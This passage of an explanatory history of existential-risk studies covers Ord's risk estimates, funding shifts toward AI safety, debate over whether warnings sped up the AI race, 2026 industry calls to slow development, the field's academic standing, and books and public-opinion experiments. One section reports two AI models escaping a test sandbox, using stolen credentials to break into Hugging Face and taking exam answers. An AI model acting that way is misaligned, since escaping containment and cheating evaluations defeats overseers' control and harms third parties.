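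Ord explained his reasoning in *#72*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). For natural dangers, he could use humanity's record of survival. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If nature had a 1% chance of ending the species each century, the chance of surviving that long would be 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about two in a billion. Ord inferred that the natural risk is probably below one in 2,000 per century.

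No such record exists for AI, so Ord split the question into two judgements. He gave a 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity within a century, and a 20% chance that humanity would then lose control of its future:

0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

Splitting the estimate into two numbers shows where people disagree, but it does not make either number more reliable. Someone who sees only a 2% chance that humanity would lose control gets a risk of one in 100. Someone who now thinks smarter-than-human AI is almost certain this century, and keeps Ord's estimate for losing control, gets about one in five. Ord also assumed that people would respond to the dangers as they became more obvious. He put the total existential risk at one in three if people mostly carried on as before.

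This ranking could guide both donations and career choices. Removing a hundredth of the risk from AI would lower the total by 0.1 percentage points, as much as eliminating the risk from nuclear war. A donor who accepted the table would therefore choose nuclear security only if the money could remove a share of the nuclear risk about a hundred times larger than the share of the AI risk it could remove.

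The comparison is imprecise. Ord warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. If his AI estimate was three times too high and his nuclear war estimate three times too low, the ratio falls from 100 to about 11. With the opposite errors, it rises to 900. MichaelA (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, thought that even a factor of three suggested too much certainty, and could not tell which kinds of AI disaster Ord's estimate covered. The comparison also depends on how risks are categorized. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that war between great powers adds more than one percentage point to the total risk, largely by making other disasters more likely. That is over ten times his figure for nuclear war, so preventing war looks much more valuable when the estimate includes the indirect effects of war.

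Readers also applied the ranking selectively. MichaelA suggested that 80,000 Hours might want to give more attention to unforeseen dangers, which Ord had rated far above nuclear war and climate change. But it is hard to start a research centre for dangers that nobody has thought of, whereas AI already had a bestselling book, a list of research problems and jobs to fill.

80,000 Hours had ranked AI first since 2016, so Ord's table did not cause the shift, but it gave people a number to quote. *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023) mentions that Andrew Leigh, an Australian politician, used the table's total in a speech. The article expresses more concern about climate change, nuclear weapons and engineered diseases than about AI.

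### How far the field moved

By June 2022, about 40% of the money the FTX Future Fund had given to AI, biological risks and recovery from catastrophe had gone to AI. AI safety received about 85% of Open Philanthropy's commitments to AI safety and biosecurity in 2024 and 84% in 2025, while the combined total roughly doubled. The two funders had different preferences and divided their grants differently, so comparing them makes the trend look more precise than it is.

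Job figures, such as the fiftyfold rise in 80,000 Hours' estimates of the AI safety workforce, show that AI safety work grew but don't measure its share of the field. Not all the new workers had moved from studying other risks. Many trained as computer scientists and might never have worked on existential risk if AI had not been involved.

The subjects of published research changed much less. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) grouped papers on global catastrophic and existential risk by the sources they cite. Among the groups focused on a specific danger, AI was the largest and climate change a close second. Each subject's share of the papers had stayed fairly similar since 2010. Nuclear war did not form its own group, despite its long history as a subject of research.

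The review could have missed much of the funding's effect. Its search found only works that use the terms "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk", and a technical paper on making language models safer may use neither. AI companies also publish much of their research on their own websites. The researchers collected their data in July 2024, before the largest increases in funding. The review therefore shows that not all academics who write about catastrophe as a subject switched to AI, but it doesn't measure how much AI safety research the new money paid for.

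The clearest institutional change came in March 2025, when the charity 80,000 Hours announced in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that it would concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Its staff thought companies could plausibly build AGI by 2030, much sooner than most staff had expected five years earlier. They also thought there was still time to influence the laws and customs that would govern it.

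80,000 Hours kept its old articles on other problems but planned to produce very little new work on them. Its job board would still list jobs unrelated to AI, though fewer would qualify. It continued to cover biosecurity where AI affected the danger. The charity called the decision a bet and admitted that other areas "will be more neglected" as a result. Under its own three-part test, extra work on a problem is more valuable when the problem is neglected, so each organisation that moves from pandemics or nuclear war to AI slightly strengthens the case for others to keep working on those problems.

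### Whether the warnings helped to start the race

Some critics, including people within the field, think that the warnings about superintelligence sped up its development. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone to accelerate AGI, by getting people interested in it, helping DeepMind get funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but the history partly supports his claim.

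DeepMind's founders met Thiel through the 2010 Singularity Summit, and Thiel's fund became one of their first large investors when few others would pay for research on general AI. Jaan Tallinn also invested. Shane Legg, one of the founders, had followed the work of Yudkowsky's institute for years and considered AI the greatest danger of the century.

Fear of DeepMind then contributed to the founding of OpenAI. After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Musk worried about what Google might do with it. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. They launched OpenAI that December. Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million in 2017, and Holden Karnofsky joined its board to encourage attention to safety.

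Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they wanted to give safety more weight. Tallinn led its first investment round. The next year, Sam Bankman-Fried's companies invested about $500 million in Anthropic, more than three times what the FTX Future Fund had given to charitable causes by then. Each new company was founded partly for safety reasons, and each added to the competition.

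The field had limited influence inside the companies. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, two of whose members had ties to effective altruism, dismissed Altman because it did not trust him to be candid. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days.

The usual reply is that the race would have happened anyway. Google had its own deep-learning team before it bought DeepMind, and its researchers published the design behind modern language models in 2017. Chip makers had developed fast processors for video games, and several large companies were already competing for AI researchers. The warnings therefore probably did not create the race. They may have made it start earlier, because early money and talented recruits matter most before a technology has proved profitable, but nobody can say how many years earlier.

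*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) offers a different defence, a "Race to the Top" in which a company that builds AI carefully forces its rivals to become more careful too. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in those practices. He admits this works better for a leading company, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall.

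His anecdotes about recruitment make the mechanism plausible, but they come from someone with a large stake in the question and don't show that the safety gains outweigh the acceleration. Amodei himself does not think the strategy is enough. He wants laws because, he wrote, a single company's defection could put the public at risk (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

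Safety research can have the same double effect. Jan Leike helped to develop a method that trains language models using people's judgements of the models' answers. This method makes models more likely to do what users want and to refuse some dangerous requests. It also made ChatGPT pleasant to use, and ChatGPT's success persuaded other companies to spend far more on competing models.

### Present harms and other dangers

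Like some critics of the pause letter, an editorial in the journal *Nature* complained in June 2023 that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harms AI already causes.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of the complaint in three survey experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States. Some participants read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. Their results, published in 2025, showed that the headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. In every group, people remained more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

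This is good evidence against the idea that the public has a fixed amount of worry to divide. It is weaker evidence about politicians, who have limited time, and donors, who have limited money. The EU's AI Act covers both discriminatory systems and catastrophic risks from the largest models, so legislators can deal with both at once. But a company asked about the data it has used may still prefer to discuss a future disaster.

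People working on other catastrophes have a stronger complaint about money. Seth Baum and David Denkenberger have published more than anyone else in the literature that Jehn and colleagues reviewed, but Baum has struggled to find donors for his institute. In April 2025 ALLFED, the disaster-food group that Denkenberger co-founded, publicly appealed for $800,000 to avoid cutting half its programmes. Tallinn's fund recommended a grant to ALLFED that year of less than 4% of that amount.

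These groups can't show that AI took money they would otherwise have received. Some donors care only about AI and would not have paid for research on emergency food. MacArthur left nuclear security for its own reasons. Biosecurity has gained from the wider boom, since Coefficient Giving's commitments to it more than doubled in 2025. The groups that have struggled most are small and work on subjects with few other donors and no wealthy related industry.

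### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment during a cybersecurity exam. Without being told to, they reached the internet, used stolen credentials to enter the systems of the software platform Hugging Face and took the answers to the exam. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the breach shook Altman, who said companies might have to "pace the rate of AI development" so that society had time to prepare.

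A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta were among the signatories (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They were worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them. Bostrom's book had centred on this process, and by the time of the statement AI was writing most of Anthropic's code.

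The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development, such as ways to verify that a rival had slowed, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Companies could accept this request much more easily than the 2023 demand for an immediate pause, partly because it required nothing of them until the tools existed.

Amodei went further on 12 September and called for a slower pace of AI development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed the idea within nine hours. They signed a voluntary accord at the White House later that month. On 30 November Amodei published an outline for legislation. He still opposed a general pause as impractical and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits.

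Stanton sets out the five parts of the plan. Companies would have to report serious incidents and assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and officials could block dangerous training or releases. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with nearly the same access as employees. A waiting period would prevent a much more capable model from immediately helping to build the next one. The law would also moderate the speed of progress across the industry.

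Amodei suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic had already adopted a 14-day wait for itself. Because training also takes time, a 90-day wait would allow fewer than four rounds of self-improvement a year, and a 14-day wait fewer than 26. The rule would limit how often AI could improve its successor but not the size of each improvement, which may be why Amodei also wanted to limit the industry's overall speed.

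Other companies made proposals the same day. Altman and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI could surpass people, and for each company to prove its safeguards before crossing the next threshold (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Hassabis endorsed a British proposal for a global pact to keep humans in control.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies shape to keep out smaller ones. He argued that large laboratories could afford the fixed costs of compliance, but that businesses adapting many small models could not. Amodei's plan is aimed at frontier models, so the strength of this objection depends on which models legislators decide to cover. Exempting smaller models would protect those businesses but leave out systems that anyone can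 download and strip of their safeguards.

Congress had passed none of this by early December. Democrats, who take control of both houses in January 2027, have promised to make AI a priority, but they would need either Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

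## The size of the field and its standing in universities

Existential-risk studies attracts far more money and attention than it did ten years ago, but it is still a small academic field. In 2023 researchers published just over 150 papers and books that used its main terms, and some of those mentioned the subject only in passing.

The field's size is also unusually hard to measure. People use "existential risk" for a threat to a company or an industry, and medical papers use it for a threat to one patient. Searching for dangers to humanity as a whole brings in a large theological literature on the apocalypse. No journal covers the whole field, so researchers cannot measure it by counting one journal's articles. Sundaram and Mani add that much of the work appears in reports, on the Effective Altruism Forum or in informally shared Google documents, which academic databases mostly miss.

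Even researchers at the centre of the field don't always use its vocabulary. Florian Jehn of ALLFED, a group that researches food supply in disasters, worked on a 2024 study of how seaweed could help feed people after a nuclear war. The study mentions neither existential nor global catastrophic risk, so Jehn's own count of the literature doesn't include it.

### From 3,437 documents to 1,105

That count, by Jehn and colleagues, is the most careful. On 3 July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of academic work, for "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk" in titles, abstracts and, where available, full texts. The search found 3,437 documents, many of them irrelevant.

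The team sorted the documents by comparing their reference lists. Papers on the same subject tend to cite the same earlier work, so software can group them without analysing their text. A shared reference counts for less if many documents cite it, because otherwise a few famous works would make almost everything look related. If 200 documents in the collection cite Bostrom's 2002 paper, any two of them gain 1/200 of a point of similarity for sharing it. If only four cite a certain study of volcanic ash, any two of those gain 1/4 of a point, or 50 times as much.

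The researchers set aside roughly half the documents because they had no connection to the main group, along with very small groups and weakly linked documents. They then read titles and abstracts from the remaining groups and removed eight groups that most of them judged irrelevant. Later they dropped three small groups that contained very few useful papers. This left 1,105 documents in ten groups, on topics including AI, climate change, pandemics, governance, and food supply after a disaster.

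Some of the 1,105 documents that passed the filter hardly discuss catastrophe. The filter can also exclude a relevant paper because it cites unusual sources or because its reference list in OpenAlex is incomplete. When the team checked the unconnected documents by hand, they found a few important enough to discuss, including a well-known critique of the field by Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp.

The field's growth is clearer than its total size. The literature grew from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, or about 23% a year, doubling every three to four years. Output dipped in 2020, although papers on pandemics increased, probably because researchers turned to Covid-19.

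Sundaram and Mani found far fewer documents in two commercial catalogues, Scopus and Web of Science.

| Catalogue and search | Documents up to 2024 |
|---|---|
| OpenAlex, either term | 3,437 |
| OpenAlex, either term, after filtering | 1,105 |
| Scopus, "existential risk" | 455 |
| Scopus, "global catastrophic risk" | 131 |
| Web of Science, "existential risk" | 244 |
| Web of Science, "global catastrophic risk" | 76 |

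The two Scopus searches found at most 586 different documents, since some papers may use both terms. The unfiltered OpenAlex total is about six times as large. OpenAlex's full-text searching probably explains most of the gap. A standard Scopus search covers titles, abstracts and keywords, so it misses a paper that mentions existential risk only in its conclusion. OpenAlex also lists more work from outside journals, and Sundaram and Mani looked only at literature in English.

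After filtering, the OpenAlex figure is only about twice the Scopus one. The two are still not quite comparable, because Sundaram and Mani, who call their analysis "crude", did not report removing irrelevant results. The two counts suggest that the academic literature up to 2024 contained between several hundred and about a thousand relevant works.

### Who writes the papers

Authors in the United States and Britain contribute about 60% of the publications in the OpenAlex review. Sundaram and Mani found a similar share, 64.8%, with South American authors on 3.4% of papers, authors from southern and south-eastern Asia on 3.6%, and African authors on 1.1%. A search for English phrases will miss work in Chinese or Spanish, so the method may exaggerate the imbalance. But most of the field's institutions and conferences are in the same two countries, which makes it harder for people elsewhere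 to join.

About 75% of the authors are men, according to an estimate by Jehn and colleagues, who used software that guesses gender from first names. The share rises to about 85% in research on food and resilience, while research on pandemics and biotechnology comes closest to an even split. None of the ten most prolific authors is a woman. The team attributes this partly to the field's origins in philosophy and technical subjects, where men have long been the majority.

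A small number of people wrote most of the papers on food and on the field's basic concepts. Many of the most prolific authors worked at ALLFED, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Cambridge centre or Bostrom's institute in Oxford. Other subjects, such as climate change, have many more authors per paper. The literature therefore seems to have a small core of specialists and many more people who write on the subject once or twice. That core is fragile, since one of the four organisations has closed, another has a single core member, and ALLFED has had to appeal for money.

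### Counting people

Sundaram and Mani do not try to count the people in the field. Few institutions use the field's terms, and some relevant researchers work for think tanks concerned with the collapse of civilisations or the long-term future. Staff figures for individual organisations still give some idea of the field's scale. Even Bostrom's institute had only about 40 people at its largest.

AI safety is much larger. 80,000 Hours, a charity that recruits for the field, estimates that around 1,000 people work on alignment and control alone. The figure is rough and depends on who is included. An engineer who trains a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests could count as a safety researcher or as an ordinary product developer.

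Jehn and colleagues cite a 2022 study that collected AI alignment research from many sources and found only a small fraction of it in conventional academic outlets. The number of papers is therefore a poor guide to the size of the workforce, especially in AI.

### Journals, jobs and degrees

Papers on the field's basic concepts appear most often in *Futures*, a journal about long-range forecasting and planning. Work on AI often appears in *AI & Society*. Jehn and colleagues would like a free journal for the whole field, but they accept that the field may be too small for one. They also see a case for publishing in other disciplines' journals, where papers on volcanoes or epidemics can reach specialists who don't read journals about existential risk.

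Jobs are also scattered. Sundaram and Mani list only four university institutes devoted mainly to existential and global catastrophic risk, including Bostrom's, which has closed. They list another 14 for which it is one focus among several, including centres for international security at Stanford, health security at Johns Hopkins, AI at Berkeley and engineering risk at the University of California, Los Angeles. Someone who wants a long academic career in the subject will therefore usually need to also be employable as a political scientist, an epidemiologist or a computer scientist.

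Few degrees are dedicated to the subject, although Cambridge now offers a master's in global risk. Most students write about it while taking a degree in something else. At Oxford, for example, the Global Priorities Institute ran scholarships for doctoral students in philosophy and economics, according to its *Current job openings*.

### The Global Priorities Institute

The Global Priorities Institute opened at Oxford in January 2018 to study how people can do the most good. Existential risk was one of its main subjects, alongside population ethics, animal welfare and the possible moral status of AI systems. It tried to interest other academics in its questions and published in journals they already read.

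The Global Priorities Institute succeeded in philosophy. The web page announcing its closure lists papers by its staff in the leading journals *Ethics*, *The Journal of Philosophy* and *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, including David Thorstad's criticisms of the case for reducing existential risk. In economics, outside affiliates, rather than staff, wrote the papers in the most prestigious journals, the *American Economic Review* and *Econometrica*. The institute also trained young economists before their doctorates, and 14 of them went on to universities such as Chicago, Stanford and MIT.

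Donors paid for much of this. Open Philanthropy awarded the institute about $3.1 million in February 2018 to hire three early-career fellows without tenure, and later gave $3.3 million for more such posts. Further awards of $2.3 million, $2.5 million and $3.1 million brought the foundation's total to about $14.3 million. Two private donors promised another £2 million at the start, according to EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute*.

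The institute closed at the end of July 2025, fifteen months after Bostrom's. It gave no reason on its closing page, and it is unclear from the public record whether the cause was money, the university or the plans of the people running it. A shortage of respectable publications is an unlikely cause.

The closure shows that success in leading journals is not enough to make a research institute permanent. An institute can produce good papers for years on temporary posts and outside grants without its university making any lasting commitment to the subject. An endowed chair, like the one at Cambridge, gives much better protection. The institute's work is easier to continue than a laboratory's, though, because many of its collaborators already had jobs in philosophy and economics departments.

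### Disaster, climate and security researchers

Disaster specialists usually divide a risk into four parts: hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response. In a flood, the hazard is the rising river and the exposure is the number of people living beside it. Their vulnerability depends on things like how well their houses are built. The response is what people do about the flood, which can make matters worse. Existential-risk researchers have more often started with the hazard and asked whether it could kill everyone.

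Some of them, particularly at Cambridge, have since adopted the four-part approach. Disaster research seems to have influenced existential-risk studies more than the reverse.

Aircraft could cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, which might do no catastrophic harm by itself. But if a war stopped the flights, the warming that the particles had been hiding would arrive very quickly. The wider approach helps researchers notice this danger, which a list of separate hazards could easily miss. Specialists disagree about how serious the danger is, and Andy Parker and Peter Irvine judged the risk to be low in a 2018 study.

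Some climate scientists have taken up the field's questions. Johan Rockström, Hans Joachim Schellnhuber and Timothy Lenton, all prominent in earth science, joined Kemp in a 2022 paper on catastrophic warming. Others had reached the subject independently. The Stern Review, a 2006 report on the economics of climate change, treated possible human extinction as one morally acceptable reason to give future benefits less weight. Climate researchers also use "existential" more loosely, sometimes for a threat to one community or country. Jehn and colleagues think that most of the climate papers they reviewed come from existential-risk researchers thinking about climate, and fewer from climate scientists thinking about global catastrophe.

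Security researchers had even less need of the new vocabulary, because they had been studying nuclear war since 1945. Recent simulations of nuclear winter and the resulting famine mostly fall outside the OpenAlex review, whose team found no paper that explicitly treated war between great powers as a global catastrophic risk. Diplomats' priorities look very different from the field's. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson searched the UN's digital library for mentions of existential hazards and found that 69% concerned nuclear war, whereas AI accounts for about a quarter of the field's yearly publications.

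A few outside scholars have openly rejected the field's approach. Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods argued in 2021 that it relies too much on probability and technical fixes, and is too open to authoritarian solutions. Most people in neighbouring disciplines seem not to have engaged with the field.

### "Democratising Risk"

Cremer and Kemp made a similar case from inside the field. Cremer had been a research scholar at Bostrom's institute, and Kemp worked at the Cambridge centre. They released their paper in December 2021, and in the later version, *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp 2024), they argue that a "techno-utopian approach" still dominates the field. They mean a combination of transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism, which together make the loss of a vast, technologically advanced future the worst thing that could happen.

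Cremer and Kemp argue that few people hold these views. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that judges actions by their results, and total utilitarians are a small part of that family. In a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association, 90% of the 760 respondents were men. That figure is weak evidence about existential-risk researchers, many of whom entered the field later through effective altruism and have no interest in transhumanism. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular moral theory may be correct, but they object to relying on one theory when nobody knows which is right and the policies would affect everyone.

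They think the field's institutions make this worse. Its main centres are in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area. Very rich people pay for much of the research and often advise the organisations they fund. Researchers then take their conclusions to governments, so their personal values can influence policy without the public noticing.

Cremer and Kemp propose separating questions of fact from questions of value. A volcanologist can estimate how many people an eruption would kill without deciding whether a future without space travel would be a tragedy. Philosophers can argue separately about the value of the future, and citizens should have a say in which risks are worth taking. This separation would make it easier to see where researchers disagree, though values would still influence the science because someone has to choose which dangers to study first.

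One of Cremer and Kemp's examples is Ord's treatment of AI in *The Precipice*, where he rated it as the greatest danger but recommended research on making it safe rather than a delay. They suspected an unstated belief that nobody can stop a powerful technology. As a counterexample, they pointed to weather modification, which the American military tried in Vietnam. Governments banned its hostile use in a treaty that opened for signature in 1977. Cremer and Kemp's complaint looks stronger now that the heads of leading AI companies have called for slower development. But nobody stood to make large profits from weather weapons, so the treaty is limited evidence that a ban on AI would work.

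### The dispute over publication

In a forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer described how the paper came about. The published text was the 28th version. More than 20 people had reviewed it, about half of them chosen because they were likely to disagree. Some reviewers improved the argument, but others accused the pair of bad intentions, and some senior scholars tried to stop publication for fear of offending donors. Cremer wrote that the best predictor of a hostile review was how strongly the reviewer identified with effective altruism. Other people thanked them privately but did not want their names connected with the paper.

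Several funders replied in the comments. William MacAskill said he was sorry about what they had been through and offered to fund detailed criticism of effective altruism and longtermism. Another grant-maker promised not to hold such papers against anyone in his decisions. A third commenter wrote that whoever had predicted trouble with donors "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy".

Other readers thought the paper deserved harsh criticism. One called it poorly argued because it covered too many subjects and asserted some points with only a citation or two. This reader also complained that it ignored the case for developing protective technologies first and the difficulty of giving future generations a vote, and asked what "tried to prevent" publication meant and whether anyone had threatened to withdraw money. Cremer's post does not name the people involved or quote their messages, so outsiders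 cannot check this part of the account.

This reader added that funders have a responsibility to limit the reach of wrong arguments that could do harm. Others objected strongly, and one warned that the idea could lead to "some pretty dark places". The exchange makes the authors' worry easier to understand, though no funder in the discussion endorsed the idea.

Cremer also proposed reforms, including breaking up the largest funding bodies, protecting whistle-blowers and making grant decisions more transparent. After FTX collapsed, an effective altruist wrote in the forum post *If EA community building could be net negative what follows* that there had been surprisingly little public discussion of adopting them.

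In the essay *How effective altruists ignored risk* (January 2023), Cremer called existential risk a field "funded, populated, and driven by EAs". That describes several of the specialist organisations fairly well, but it is less accurate for the wider literature, which has many occasional authors from climate science, public health and other disciplines.

The field did not expel its critics. An anthology edited by two Cambridge researchers reprinted the paper in 2024. Kemp also co-wrote the OpenAlex review, which repeats several of the paper's complaints about diversity and method. Open Philanthropy paid for that review, which is good evidence that the foundation had not blacklisted him, though a less established researcher might still hesitate to take the same risk.

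## Popular books and media campaigns

Most people who have heard of existential risk learned about it from a bestseller, an interview or a news story rather than from the field's papers. Carl Sagan took nuclear winter directly to the public in 1983 and lost some credibility by doing so. Later authors took the same risk with their own credibility, and from 2020 they usually had an organised movement to help them sell books.

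### Four books

Martin Rees published *Our Final Century* in 2003, nine years before he helped launch the Cambridge centre. He gave present civilisation no better than even odds of surviving to 2100. He worried most about biology, because a single person with the right training might release an engineered virus, on purpose or by mistake. His odds cover any collapse of civilisation, including one people could recover from, so they do not conflict with Toby Ord's one in six for an existential catastrophe. Rees often tells audiences that he wanted a question mark after the title, but his British publisher removed it and the American one changed the title to *Our Final Hour*. He had no movement behind him to buy copies, but newspapers were more likely to cover him than a transhumanist philosopher because he was Astronomer Royal.

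In *The Precipice*, Ord argued that since 1945 humanity's power has grown faster than its wisdom. He wanted people to reduce existential risk and keep it low before deciding what to do with the long future they had secured. The book came out in Britain on 5 March 2020 and in America on 24 March. In *Toby Ord's The Precipice is published*, a colleague who had worked on the book for 18 months asked supporters to review it online and share quotations, and Ord gave away the opening chapters. Covid-19 ruined the book tour but made the subject topical. The book's page at The Nile, a bookseller, quotes the New Yorker calling it "made for the present moment" and the Sunday Times praising its science, but booksellers choose quotations to sell books, so these are weak evidence of what the average review was like. In September 2021 Boris Johnson, then British prime minister, quoted Ord at the United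 Nations in a speech comparing humanity to a reckless teenager.

William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) made the case for longtermism to general readers. He gave more space than Ord to dangers other than extinction, such as one set of values taking permanent hold. The publisher had planned a small print run, as for most philosophy books, so MacAskill's team sought early orders to persuade it to print more. Supporters who joined the *What We Owe The Future April EA pre-order campaign* got a chance to discuss the book with him over Zoom. That August, he was on the cover of *Time* and the subject of a *New Yorker* profile. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander joked that MacAskill was the greatest English writer since Shakespeare by the standard that a book is mainly an excuse for a publicity campaign.

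*What We Owe the Future* reached number seven on the *New York Times* hardcover nonfiction list, with a dagger to show that some shops had reported bulk orders. Student groups had bought copies for reading courses, and a member of the campaign said such purchases were a minority of sales. Alexander later put worldwide sales at 100,000, without giving a source. Hachette Book Group's page for the book quotes the *Boston Review* calling it instructive and intelligent. The reviewer, the philosopher Kieran Setiya, also disputed a premise that supports much of MacAskill's argument, that adding happy people makes the world better. After FTX collapsed in November, reporters who had been asking MacAskill about the distant future asked about Sam Bankman-Fried instead.

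Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of MIRI, were much blunter in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argued that engineers "grow" modern AI systems through training rather than design them piece by piece, so nobody can choose exactly what goals a system ends up with. They largely followed Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* but concluded that governments should agree on an international halt.

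Soares told supporters in *Eliezer and I wrote a book* that 10,000 advance orders would give the book a good chance of becoming a bestseller. The book entered the *New York Times* lists at number seven for combined print and e-book sales and number eight for hardcover sales, according to *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. Its endorsers included Yoshua Bengio, former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon. In its fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) described journalists' reactions as "often polarized" and admitted that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than it earned.

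One of the more damaging reviews of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was Clara Collier's *More Was Possible*, published in Asterisk, a magazine close to effective altruism. She described MIRI as increasingly isolated within AI safety. The book proposed banning anyone from owning more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, at a time when companies were training their leading models on tens of thousands.

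Interviews and videos probably reached more people than the books did. MIRI counts millions of views for its authors' appearances. A 2025 video by 80,000 Hours about "AI 2027", a fictional account of an AI takeover, drew more than five million views. But a view can last a few seconds, and these totals include some people several times.

### Twenty-two words

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. Its signers declared that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

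The Center kept the statement short to get more signatures. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, told the *New York Times* that a long menu of proposed remedies would have diluted the message. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had not signed the pause letter, all signed the statement, as did Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Bill Gates and hundreds of researchers. People could sign whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%, and whether or not they supported a pause. Because the statement was so vague, signing it did not commit anyone to a specific action.

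Governments responded more with attention than with rules. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, had met the three company heads the week before the statement, and on 7 June he announced the summit later held at Bletchley Park. In September Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read the statement aloud to the European Parliament. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay by the Cambridge centre's co-founder Huw Price, notes that the question had also reached the White House. The statement was probably not the main cause of this attention, since Britain had announced its £100 million AI taskforce in April. No government came to treat AI as it treats nuclear war. In 2024 a House of Lords committee concluded that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out a catastrophe, as *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact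 prevent cultural imposition* recounts.

### Experiments on readers

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) measured how much headlines about AI catastrophe change people's minds by showing them to randomly chosen participants and comparing their answers with those of participants who saw no headlines. On a five-point scale, people who read five of the headlines rated AI's ability to cause a catastrophe 0.25 to 0.28 points higher, equivalent to about one reader in four moving up a single step. On a ten-point scale, the effect was 0.31 points and was no longer statistically reliable after they corrected for the number of tests.

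*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* reports an experiment by Johanna, an Oxford master's student, who divided 1,200 Americans into groups that read a frightening article, a hopeful one, a mixture of the two, or nothing. The frightening article raised people's estimates of the danger most. Of those who read it, 9% called the risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of those who read nothing. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, but the differences between them were too small to be reliable. Johanna warned that she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses. She also used only one article of each kind, so something other than tone could explain part of the result.

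Studies without a comparison group often report larger changes. In one survey described in *AI x-risk in the news*, median concern rose by more than 2.5 points out of ten after people read an *Economist* article. But people who answer the same question before and after reading a warning can easily guess what the researcher hopes to see, and may answer accordingly.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a talk Soares gave at Harvard in March 2026. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered questions both before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among the 15 who knew little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among the ten self-described experts,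 two lowered their estimates and none raised them. One limitation is that Soares was testing the effect of his own talk. Another is that the audience's starting estimate was unusually high, since the median answer to a similar question in a 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans a packet of articles about AI disasters. Afterwards the readers took a darker view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The evidence was inconclusive on whether they had become more afraid of losing control of AI, the danger closest to the field's argument. The team also gave 718 other people neutral articles that described AI either in human terms, as something that "thinks", or in mechanical ones. The wording made little or no difference. Readers seem to respond more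 to what a text claims about AI than to whether it describes AI in human terms.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages about AI and asked which were most and least likely to make them do something, such as sign a petition. Messages about jobs and children ranked highest, and messages about extinction ranked last of six themes. This method only compares messages with each other, so a message that ranks last may still persuade people, and those who choose a message in a survey may not go on to sign a petition. Even with these limits, the result raises doubts about the movement's use of extinction in its book titles.

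### Campaigns and the technology itself

The Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally.

| Survey | More concerned than excited | Main events since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|
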